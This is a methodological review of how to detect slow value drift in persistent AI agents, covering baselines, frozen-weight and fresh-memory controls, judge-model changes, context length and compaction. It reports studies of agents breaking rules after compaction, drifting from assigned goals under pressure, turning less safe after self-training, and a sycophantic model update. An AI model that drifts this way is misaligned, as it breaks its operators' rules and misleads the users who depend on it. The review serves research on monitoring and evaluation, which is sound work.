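# Detecting slow value drift in AI agents: baselines, control conditions and statistical power

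## What slow value drift is and what can be mistaken for it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads text, produces an action (a web search, an email, a few lines of code), reads the result and moves on to the next action. Most agents have started every task from nothing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, contrast this episodic design with persistent agents, which keep preferences, open commitments and lessons from past mistakes between sessions. A persistent agent can work for the same company for weeks, and its owner may reasonably ask whether on day 60 it still weighs honesty against convenience, or caution against speed, the way it did on day 1.

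Value drift is a lasting change in how an agent weighs competing considerations. When the drift is slow, each day's behavior looks like the previous day's, so only a measurement can show the change. But several ordinary factors can also change the measurement even when the values have not changed.

### The parts of an agent and which of them change

Four parts of an agent matter here. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets and that determine how likely the model is to produce each next piece of text. The instructions are text from the developer or operator that the program gives the model in every session. The context is all the text the model reads before its next output, including the instructions. The memory is a store of notes or records that outlasts a session.

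A trained model retains nothing of what passes through it. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it is a function from input to output, and news from after training can reach it only as part of the input. Memory gets in by that route: the program looks up some stored notes and pastes them into the context. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes the loop as two equations which, slightly shortened, read:

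$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t)$$

At step $t$, the model, with weights $\theta$, receives an input $x_t$, whatever the lookup $R$ retrieves from the memory $M_t$, and the current goals $g_t$, and produces an action $a_t$. The environment then returns an observation $o_t$, and an update rule $U$ rewrites the memory. The weights stay fixed, so $\theta$ has no time index. The agent's actions affect what is stored in memory, which in turn affects its later actions.

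An agent's context changes at every step, its memory at every session, and its instructions whenever someone edits them. Its weights change only if someone retrains or replaces the model. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes one way retraining could become routine, in which a laboratory might train the deployed model every few days on recent conversations and events.

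An agent can still change when its weights are fixed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested the recall of agents with different memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions. With one small model, a design that keeps rewriting its notes within a word limit had lost 88% of the planted facts by session 50, while a design that stores the raw history had lost none. Forgetting is different from a change of values, but an agent that forgets that a client wants to hear about every delay may start to behave less candidly. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two related processes that could each cause value drift but are not themselves value drift. In semantic drift, repeated summarizing distorts facts, and in procedural drift, poor routines become entrenched.

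### A definition one can measure

Take an agent that handles orders and customer mail for a parts supplier. A delivery will be late. The agent can tell the customer now and risk the order, or leave the delay out. Put this same choice to a copy of the agent on day 0 and to another copy on day 60, several times each, and count how often it discloses the delay. With a set of $n$ such conflicts, let $p_i(t)$ be the probability that the agent picks the honest or cautious option in conflict $i$ on day $t$. The value score is the average,

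$$V(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(t),$$

and value drift is a difference $V(t) - V(0)$ that persists at later tests. The definition asks for the same situations at different times. It makes no claim about what the agent wants deep down.

*Value Drifts* (2025) applies a measure of the same form to models still in training, namely the change between two training checkpoints in the probability that a model takes a given stance on a topic. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) defines drift more loosely. It studies simulated societies in which language models play personas with assigned values, and compares each persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over the complete history. On the strict scoring, between 1.9% and 6.4% of personas drifted, depending on the model. These figures are hard to interpret as value drift in the sense above. Later conversations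 need not pose the same choices as the first two, so a persona may appear to change because its circumstances changed. The complete history also includes the first two conversations, which makes the two measurements more similar and can hide a late change.

### Changed values, or a new input to the same values?

Suppose the supplier's agent has noted over 60 days that customers who heard about delays tended to cancel, and it now discloses fewer delays. It may care less about honesty, or it may have the same values but now expect disclosure to lead to more cancellations.

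Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, takes the first view, arguing that some new beliefs change, at least functionally, what an agent treats as important. His example is an agent that stores the conclusion that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. Its core values of being helpful, harmless and honest to people would then apply very differently. But the agent still has those core values, so the example can also support the other view. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) builds on this distinction between core values and how they apply. It writes expressed values as $v = C(P, E)$, where $P$ is the weights, $E$ the surrounding context and $C$ the reasoning that combines them. On this account, the weights hold a latent core, and context shapes only how it is expressed.

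The philosopher Chalmers offers Herd some support with a different argument. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that what a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity that belongs to a thread of conversation memory, not as the abstract model. If the memory is part of the agent, then a change in the memory can be a change in the agent's values.

An experiment on an agent with fixed weights cannot settle whether its values changed or only its inputs did. The agent's answer to question $q$ is $f_\theta(q, M)$, where $\theta$ is its weights and $M$ is its notes. Under Herd's description, the agent is $\theta$ and $M$ together, so its values changed when $M$ did. Under the rival description, $M$ is only an input, and the values are the whole function $f_\theta$, which did not change. Both descriptions predict that deleting the notes restores the old answers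 and that copying the notes into a fresh agent reproduces the new ones. They differ only in whether this result counts as a change in values. Under both, it would count as one if retraining the weights had produced the new answers.

One finding makes the "same values, better informed" description harder to defend. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's thrift, impatience or appetite for risk, then set them professional tasks to which those traits were irrelevant. In all eight models, the memories degraded the agents' choice of tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The memories can still be called an input, but they are harder to call information, because they contained nothing relevant to the task. A test can make use of this by including conflicts to which the stored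 facts are irrelevant. The definition of value drift above works under either description because it covers the whole agent, including its memory.

### Seven other reasons for a changed score

A measured score is a sum of several things, and drift is only one of them. A simple model for one run (one complete history of one agent) at one test is

$$Y = \mu + D + G + W + L + S + P + J + \varepsilon$$

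- $\mu$ is the expected starting score, and $D$ is the value drift that agents of this kind show on average.
- $G$ is chance divergence: how far this particular run has wandered from the average run.
- $W$ is the effect of how the questions are worded.
- $L$ is the effect of a long context, whatever the text in it happens to be about.
- $S$ is the effect of situations that differ from those of the first test.
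- $P$ is the effect of a change in the model service that the provider runs.
- $J$ is the effect of a change in the scorer, human or machine.
- $\varepsilon$ is random sampling.

Sampling noise arises because a language model outputs probabilities, and the program draws each piece of text from them at random. A little of this noise remains even with the randomness setting at zero, because requests share a batch with other customers' requests and run on different hardware, and both affect the arithmetic. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the returned probabilities fluctuated around their averages.

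Wording and situation are easier to hold constant than context length, because an experimenter can reuse the same questions word for word. An agent with 60 days of notes usually has more to read than it had on day 0, and *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that violation rates tend to rise as context accumulates.

Changes in the service are more common than users might expect. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted model endpoints every hour for over four months. They flagged about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. If changes occur at random at those rates, a 60-day study of one endpoint has a 12% to 30% chance of encountering at least one. Their method responds to any systematic difference in model, software or hardware, so many of these changes may not affect value scores.

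Some changes do affect behavior. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three causes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, and a new instruction to be brief. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which the company at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A 60-day study of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 starting on March 1 could have been affected by all three, but one that called the model directly through Anthropic's API would not have been. The bug in particular could be mistaken for drift, because it made the agent forgetful and odd in its choices, which is what someone looking for drift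 expects to find.

The scorer matters most when a second language model grades free-text answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in such grades came from the judge grading the same question differently on repeated calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences among three judge models made up 43.8% of the variance in an average safety score. If the judge is a hosted model, its provider can update it partway through the study.

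Chance divergence occurs because an agent's memory and actions feed back into each other. Suppose two agents have the same weights, instructions and tasks, but happen to generate one different sentence on day 3. They store different notes and so start day 4 slightly different. By day 60, one may be more guarded than the other. That change is real, and the agent's owner should care about it, but it is little evidence of whether agents of this design tend to drift. Only several runs can show that.

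The additive form simplifies Messing's model and adds terms for run and time. His model also has interaction terms, for causes that work only in combination, and omitting them can mislead. For example, a model update that makes the model rely more on its notes would shift the behavior of an agent with 60 days of notes but barely affect one with none. In a comparison of the two agents, the update's effect would look exactly like drift.

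### A constructed example, and the vocabulary of testing

Suppose the supplier's agent has a text memory and works 60 daily sessions. The experimenters test it at the start and every 5 days after that, for 13 tests in total. Each time, they test a copy of the agent and then delete the copy, so the test doesn't affect the working agent's memory. Each test has 40 value conflicts with two options each, and the experimenters sample 5 answers per conflict, for 200 answers. A fixed rule, rather than a judge model, identifies which option the agent chose. The score is the share of answers in which the agent chose the honest or cautious option, and it starts at 0.80, or 160 of 200. Before seeing any data, the experimenters decide that the smallest fall that would matter to them is 0.05, or ten answers.

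The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing has changed, so that $V(t) = V(0)$. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that endless repetition would give. If every conflict has the same probability of 0.80, it is

$$\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20 / 200} \approx 0.028.$$

It shrinks a little if some conflicts are easy and others hard. For example, it is 0.026 with half of them at 0.95 and half at 0.65. This includes only sampling noise, which is enough for a claim about these 40 conflicts. A claim about value conflicts in general also has to include data noise, the uncertainty from having drawn these questions and not others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two.

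A change is the difference between two noisy scores, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score, or about 0.04. The fall that matters, 0.05, is barely larger than this. Even if nothing had changed, a later score would be at least 0.05 below the first about one time in nine. To hold false alarms (verdicts of "changed" when the null hypothesis is true) to 5% in a single comparison, the experimenters would have to ignore any difference smaller than $1.96 \times 0.04$, or 0.078. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. Under this rule, the power to detect a true fall of 0.05 is about one in four.

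Taking more samples would reduce only the sampling error. Messing found that the usual standard errors in his safety and ideology applications were 53% to 70% too small because they left out variation from judges and wording, which does not shrink as the number of questions grows. Ruling out other causes of a measured change requires a control, a comparison case that shares the rival cause but lacks the suspected one. For example, a copy of the agent with an empty memory, tested on the same days with the same questions, would usually show the effect of a change in the service too. Without a control, the supplier could take 100 samples per conflict instead of 5, lowering the standard error of the change to about 0.009. A fall of 0.05 would then be clearly detectable, but a model update in the third week could still account for all of it.

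## No-drift references: frozen weights and fresh contexts

A control for value drift is an agent that cannot have drifted, tested on the same questions at the same time as the working agent. If training updates the working agent's weights, the control is a frozen-weight copy, which keeps the day-0 weights. If only the notes in the working agent's memory change, every copy has the day-0 weights, so the control has to differ in its memory.

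### Choosing the reference

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe than the initial model after their weights were updated on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one such model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below the initial model's share. Without the initial model for comparison, this improvement could be mistaken for a full repair.

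An agent whose weights and notes both change needs more than one comparison. Let $V(\theta, M)$ be the value score with weights $\theta$ and memory $M$, and let the subscripts give the day. Then

$$V(\theta_{60}, M_{60}) - V(\theta_0, M_0) = [V(\theta_{60}, M_{60}) - V(\theta_0, M_{60})] + [V(\theta_0, M_{60}) - V(\theta_0, M_0)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of retraining on an agent with 60 days of notes, and the second is the effect of the notes on the original model. One could equally change the weights before the notes. The two orders give different splits if retraining alters how the model uses its notes, so a careful study tests all four combinations of weights and notes.

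The supplier's agent is simpler because its weights never change. As *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) stresses, a frozen model depends on being given its notes, so an experimenter can create an undrifted copy on any day by leaving the notes out. The copy has to be of the same model. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which moved stored notes between models, compared each model with its own no-memory baseline. It also cites earlier work in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did with no notes.

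The copy can start with an empty memory or with the day-0 memory. The day-0 memory keeps any customer list or house rules the supplier gave its agent at the start. With an empty memory, the copy lacks them, and their effect looks like part of the drift.

| Comparison on the same day | What a difference reflects | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Updated weights against day-0 weights, same notes | Retraining | The content of the training data and chance in training |
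| Updated agent against a frozen-weight agent that did its own 60 days of work | Allowing retraining at all | New weights and the different notes they led to |
| Day-60 notes against day-0 notes, same weights | Everything the agent wrote down | The content of the notes, their length, and chance divergence |
| Day-60 notes against an empty memory, same weights | All notes | The same, plus the starting notes |

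*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing an agent that keeps its memory with a matched agent that resets it, to isolate the effect of accumulated memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) made this kind of comparison on streams of ordinary emails. Agents with memory committed more safety violations than an agent without memory that read the same emails in the same order. But the running totals of violations also depended on which emails arrived when, so they could not show whether risk grew with the amount of memory. The study therefore used a fixed set of test cases to test copies of the memory saved at different points in the stream.

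The supplier's reference agent must not remember earlier test questions, or it will no longer be fresh by the second check. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) froze all stored state during its tests and kept the test logs out of later memory updates.

Even with a good reference, several runs are needed to rule out chance divergence. *SEABench* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier work on self-evolving agents, which found lower average safety after evolution but did not establish that evolution rather than chance had caused the failures.

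### Why the reference needs a new test at every check

Suppose the supplier's experimenters take 100 samples per conflict, so that sampling noise is small, and the agent's score falls from 0.80 on day 0 to 0.73 on day 60. Comparing with the day-0 score alone can't show whether the notes the agent took over those 60 days caused the fall. To check, the experimenters can also test the agent with its day-0 memory on day 60. If it scores 0.74, nearly all of the fall has some other cause. If it still scores 0.80, the notes are the likely cause.

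In the notation of the previous section, the agent's change since day 0 is $D + G + L + P + J$ plus noise. The effects of the service ($P$) and the scorer ($J$) also appear in a reference tested on the same day. If they affect both agents equally, subtracting the reference's change removes them and leaves $D + G + L$.

Testing the reference again does not reduce precision. With 200 answers per score, the difference between the agent's and the reference's day-60 scores has a standard error of 0.04, the same as the difference between the agent's day-60 and day-0 scores. Retesting requires 200 more answers at each of the twelve later checks, or 2,400 in all.

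The subtraction still fails in the case mentioned earlier, when a model update makes the model rely more on its notes. The experimenters can check for this by saving the day-30 notes and testing them on day 30 and again on day 60. Because the notes are identical, any change in their score beyond noise comes from the service or the scorer. If the score for the day-30 notes shifts and the score for the day-0 notes does not, the update has interacted with memory.

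A service change can also cause drift. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) recounts how an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and how OpenAI withdrew it within four days. An agent that worked through those four days could have stored notes that reflected this agreeableness and kept acting on them after the withdrawal. It would then differ from a fresh reference, which would have returned to normal. The difference would be real drift, but because the faulty update caused it, it would be little evidence about whether long work changes agents of this kind.

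### Keeping track of a hosted model

The first precaution is to use a pinned version, a dated model name that the provider promises not to repoint to a newer model. GPT-4o carried only its generic name during the April episode. But a dated name does not fix the whole configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated, with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed. With each answer, they recorded the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration used. Across 69,600 answers, each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one never accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers.

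These fingerprint changes don't show that the model's behavior changed as often. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a change of server hardware might be enough to alter it. Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked output probabilities, flagged 37 likely changes across all their endpoints but none on the 19 from OpenAI. One of those 19 was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which showed no detectable change between June and December 2025 but returned 129 fingerprints in the later study. The two studies covered different periods, and Chauvin and colleagues flagged only large shifts, so they may have missed small changes. Still, fingerprints seem far too sensitive to use as an alarm in a value study.

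A better alarm is a sentinel question, a fixed question that the experimenters send to the bare model at regular intervals. Chauvin and colleagues used the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply. Their test works as follows:

1. Collect two sets of replies from different times, with the log probabilities of the likeliest first tokens.
2. Average each token's log probability within each set, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets.
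3. Shuffle the replies between the sets many times, and count how often chance produces a difference at least as large.

On models the researchers modified themselves, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the sampled text. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that resells many models, returned log probabilities.

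An alarm of this kind is evidence that the model has changed, but not that its value score has. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states the null hypothesis of such tests as $\theta_0 = \theta_1$, meaning that the model's parameters are the same at both times. An alarm is therefore only a reason to retest the reference that day, to see whether the change affects the value score.

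The order of testing matters too. If the experimenters test the working agent in the morning and the reference in the evening, an update at noon affects only the reference. They can avoid this by interleaving the tests, putting each question to both agents within minutes of each other and in random order, so that an update partway through affects both about equally.

Running an open-weight model on one's own machines with fixed software removes most of these worries, but renting the same model from a host does not. Chauvin and colleagues flagged 37 changes, 34 of them on open-weight models.

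### When the judge changes

The supplier's scoring rule is fixed, but a study of free-text emails would probably need a judge model to grade their candor, and that model could change during the study. The simplest protection is to store every email and have one version of the judge grade them all at the end, in shuffled order, with the dates and the agents' identities removed. If the experimenters need results along the way and the judge changes, they can have the new version re-score the stored emails. The emails are the same, so any change in their grades beyond the judge's usual inconsistency comes from the new version.

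Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how large such changes can be. They took three pairs of successive open-weight models and had the old and the new version grade the same 348 machine-learning research proposals. They model a judge of version $v$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v),$$

where $z(x)$ lists the qualities of text $x$, $w_v$ is how much the judge weighs each quality, $b_v$ is its general leniency, and $g_v$ turns the total into a grade. Each of the three judge-specific parts can change, with different consequences for a drift study.

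- **Leniency.** Qwen 3.6 graded the main pool of proposals about 0.33 standard deviations more generously than Qwen 3.5. Subtracting a constant can roughly repair the average, though it leaves most of the differences between individual proposals unexplained.
- **Weighing of qualities.** Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. The average shift was only 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero.
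- **Resolution.** Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same grade, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. No correction can recover differences that the judge no longer reports.

The Gemma case shows why re-scoring only the day-0 answers can mislead. Suppose the day-0 answers are candid and the day-60 answers less so, and that a new judge treats candor the way Gemma 4 treated quality. The new judge grades the day-0 answers higher than the old one did, so it looks lenient. But it grades the day-60 answers more harshly, so correcting for leniency lowers their scores further and exaggerates the drift. The new judge therefore has to grade both sets. Even then, the measured drop depends on the judge, so it helps to report the result under both versions if the old one is still available.

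Zhang and Yang also checked whether the gap arose because the newer judges knew more. Giving both versions of the Qwen and Gemma judges the same background facts barely changed the gap, and the data ruled out an effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more.

They propose an audit of about 200 gradings before a new judge goes into use. It checks first whether the grades have collapsed onto one value, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does when the same version grades twice, and finally whether the grades have only shifted up or down overall. They fixed the thresholds after seeing part of their data, but then applied them unchanged to two pairs of hosted models. For the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit texts showed a shift of 0.45 standard deviations towards strictness, and the larger pool later showed 0.73, so the audit found the right direction but its estimate was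 too low to use for correcting grades.

### Telling a changed system from a changed judge

Some companies grade their product's outputs continuously and cannot wait for a study to end. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) built a monitor for them that helps tell whether a fall in grades comes from the product or the judge. It uses anchors, which are stored texts with fixed human grades. After every few new outputs, the current judge also grades one randomly chosen anchor. The product cannot affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades on them suggests that the judge has changed.

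Li tracks the gap with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that keeps its error guarantee however often one looks. Let $\tilde g_i$ be the gap between judge and human, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\tilde q_0$ its average for the original judge. To look for a harsher judge, the monitor multiplies together the terms

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i(\tilde q_0 - \tilde g_i),$$

where the bet $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier gradings. If the judge hasn't changed, each term averages 1, and the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With five grading criteria and two directions there are ten such products, so an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

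A separate e-process monitors the product's grades. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the product's grades do, or within a set number of items afterward (the guard window), the verdict is "judge". If the product's grades trigger an alarm and the anchors still haven't by the end of the window, the verdict is "system".

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items from two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries, with a change after item 300 and 60 runs per condition. With 200 anchors and one anchor grading per five items, switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash triggered the correct verdict in 60 of 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors and one grading per twenty items, it did so in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. But the new judge was more lenient, and the product monitor reacts only to falling grades, so this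 switch could hardly have caused a false alarm about the product.

A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the product's grades. With a guard window of 300 items, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the answers and in all 120 on the summaries. Half of those runs also contained a real decline in the product, but the verdict was still "judge" because Li's rule is not designed to identify both changes at once. This is a serious gap for a drift study, because after a "judge" verdict the experimenters still have to re-score the stored answers to find out whether the agent changed as well.

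The monitor is also slow to detect subtle changes. On the assistant answers, it needed a median of 498 items to detect the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 200 answers per check, the supplier's experimenters would need about two and a half checks, or 10 to 15 days. They test in batches, so having the judge grade all the anchors at each check is simpler and gives more information at once. The anchors should resemble the answers under study, since Mistral-Small 3.2 failed on research proposals but could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

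### The Layered Mutability experiments

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original instructions also restores its behavior. The results depended heavily on the choice of reference.

In the first one, GPT-4.1 mini started with a self-description that called for careful, thorough answers and openness about uncertainty. An edited version called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. Under the edited version, the agent had repeated conversations with users who wanted speed, and it could store notes about them. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the notes. A judge model, GPT-4.1, graded answers to five workplace dilemmas on how strongly they showed the edited style, using a scale from 1 to 7.

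A pilot study repeated the four conditions with two models (GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), three random seeds and ten tasks, which gave 240 answers. It replaced the judge with two computed measures of how far each answer was from the control's answer to the same task with the same seed. The first was the share of characters that would need editing to turn one answer into the other. The second was the distance between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

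| Condition | Description | Memory | Style grade, first experiment | Embedding distance, pilot (GPT / Claude) | Mean characters, pilot (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | original | none | 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1,580 / 1,726 |
| Edit only | edited | none | 7.0 | 0.153 / 0.130 | 508 / 1,530 |
| Edit and memory | edited | yes | 7.0 | 0.196 / 0.184 | 318 / 818 |
| Reverted | original | yes | 5.4 | 0.149 / 0.145 | 575 / 1,143 |

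For the first experiment, Tallam computes the share of the change that survived the restoration as

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

The notes clearly affected the score, since the reverted agent and the control had the same model and instructions. The edit's effect is less clear, because the users asked for speed outright, and one told the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that had kept its original description throughout might have stored the same requests and scored the same 5.4, so the experiment needed one as a reference. The judge also saw which description was in force, so its grading was not blind.

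The pilot has a similar problem, but more clearly. Its memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that the agent had not written. After the reversion, the agent therefore read the original description and the same 50 items it would have read without any edit. Its distance from the control can reflect how 50 unrelated items affect an answer, but not any remaining effect of the edit.

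Tallam acknowledges that the pilot could not separate lasting change from a general reaction to altered context because it lacked a condition with the original instructions restored and the memory cleared. A larger planned study includes this condition. But as Tallam also notes, a hosted model keeps nothing between calls, so this condition sends the same input as the control and should produce almost the same results. The planned condition with length-matched filler (uninformative text as long as the memory) seems more useful because it shows how much adding any text changes the answers.

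Another weakness is that the control's distance is zero by construction. Tallam compared each control answer with itself, which doesn't measure how far apart two ordinary answers lie. The pilot's ratio divides the reverted distance by the edit-and-memory distance, and averages 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude on embeddings. Suppose two control answers with different seeds typically lie 0.10 apart. Subtracting that noise floor from both of the GPT average distances gives a ratio of $0.049 / 0.096$, or about 0.5. A floor of 0.14 would give about 0.16. Comparing the pilot's control answers across its three seeds would give a first estimate of the noise floor.

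Length distorts the character-based distance even more. Turning a 575-character answer into one of 1,580 characters takes at least 1,005 insertions, which alone gives a distance of 0.64. The measured distance for the reverted GPT agent was 0.76. Tallam therefore gives the embedding distance more weight, arguing that cosine distance doesn't depend on length. But cosine distance ignores only the length of the vectors, and a text a third as long usually leaves out content, which can change the distance.

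The 30 ratios per model and measure come from only three seeds, and ratios from the same seed may be correlated. Tallam estimated this correlation at 0.015 to 0.079. Because of this design effect, the 30 ratios are equivalent to 18 to 27 independent ones. He then widened the confidence intervals by a factor of 1.59, based on a more cautious correlation of 0.17, and the lowest bound was still 0.68. This correction doesn't account for reusing the same ten tasks, which matters for any claim about other tasks.

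Two days before the run, Tallam recorded a rule that the larger study would go ahead only if the lower bound exceeded 0.30 on at least one measure in both models. The script that reported the result checked a weaker rule, which required only one measure in one model. Tallam disclosed the mismatch and corrected the script 42 seconds after recording the result. All four lower bounds exceeded 0.30, so the result met both rules.

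## Separating drift from the effects of a long context

The reference agent in the previous section has only the day-0 notes, so it reads much less than the working agent before each answer. Subtracting the reference agent's change in score therefore does not remove the length effect, $L$. This effect can vanish as soon as the context is short again, so it needs a separate control.

### How a long context lowers a value score

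Models can become less reliable at following an instruction as text accumulates after it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, cites work by Gamage (2026) in which models became less likely to obey instructions to leave something out as the conversation grew. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that agents' refusals of harmful tasks become unstable in long contexts.

A model can also miss relevant text. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one at a time, and asked it to flag any record it had already seen. In the second half of the ledger, the model missed 4 of 100 repeats when the original was 5 or 40 records back, but 28 of 160 when it was 150 or 300 back. In the same way, the supplier's agent might overlook an old note about a client who wants to hear about every delay.

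*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on math, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. These tasks measure ability rather than values, but an agent also needs ability to recognize that a question involves a conflict between honesty and making a sale.

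Models imitate what is already in their context, including their own mistakes. Serval's model also had to number its answers. When Serval raised one number in the history by 10, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 records later, in all 20 runs. An agent that once left out a delay might also keep leaving out delays while that message stays in its context.

### What compaction removes

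Compaction can delete an instruction altogether, because the program automatically replaces the history with a summary written by a model and continues from that. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine step that agent systems often trigger well before the context is full.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied compaction in four recent models. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and about two were missing after the tenth. Yet forcing Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to compact earlier, and so more often, barely changed their task scores. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but these rules existed only in the context. In real coding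 sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A value score is likely to depend on those instructions.

Chen measured how agents behave after such a loss. Each of nine tasks paired a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, with a later request that would break it. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. Chen had set a tight word limit for the summaries, and looser limits did less harm.

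In a smaller comparison, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message (the instructions that the program preserves), but raised the violation rate by 45 percentage points when the rule was a memory entry. Compaction is therefore less of a risk to the supplier's standing instructions than to house rules that exist only in the agent's notes.

Chen then separated deletion from length, using the model GLM-5.1:

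- With the rule visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, the model never broke it.
- With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of cases.
- With the rule put back into the same summary, violations returned to zero.

The supplier's experimenters can copy the last step by restoring a lost rule. If the score recovers, the agent still gives the rule its old weight when it can read it. The loss is temporary if the next session's instructions include the rule, but it lasts if the rule was only in notes that a summary has replaced. Chen's 5,900 tokens are too few to rule out a length effect in an agent with weeks of notes.

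### The goal-drift trading experiments

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) investigates which features of a long history change an agent's behavior. The agent manages a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt assigns it one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each simulated quarter, it reads news and a list of stocks, can look up their emissions, and buys or sells. The fast-growing stocks emit carbon and the slow-growing ones absorb it, so no purchase serves both goals.

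Arike and colleagues put the agent's goal to the test in two ways:

- **Pressure.** Over 30 quarters, emails and news articles argued for the other goal, without ever telling the agent to change its own.
- **Switching.** The agent's lasting goal was to minimize emissions, but its instructions told it to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion. This took 2 to 64 quarters. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached the target and spend 10 quarters minimizing emissions, either with or without pressure to stay with profit.

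The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had the same goal but no pressure and no earlier phase. Let $\alpha(t)$ be the amount invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal in quarter $t$, and $\theta(t)$ the budget available. Then

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_t \alpha(t)}{\sum_t \theta(t)}, \qquad GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}}).$$

If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, applies only to switching. It is the share of the final portfolio still in profit-phase stocks, minus the same share in the baseline, again with a minimum of zero. Arike and colleagues ran each condition with 20 random seeds and averaged the scores. Setting negative scores to zero biases this average upward, a problem discussed in the later section on replicate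 runs.

Under pressure, agents given a plain statement of their goal scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when agents received a stronger prompt, with instructions that this was their only goal and that they should spend their whole budget on it.

Switching goals caused more drift, even with the stronger prompt. Drift tended to increase with the length of the profit phase, the longest of which averaged about 91,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its actions in 240 runs. Agents drifted more often by failing to sell old stocks than by buying new ones of the wrong kind.

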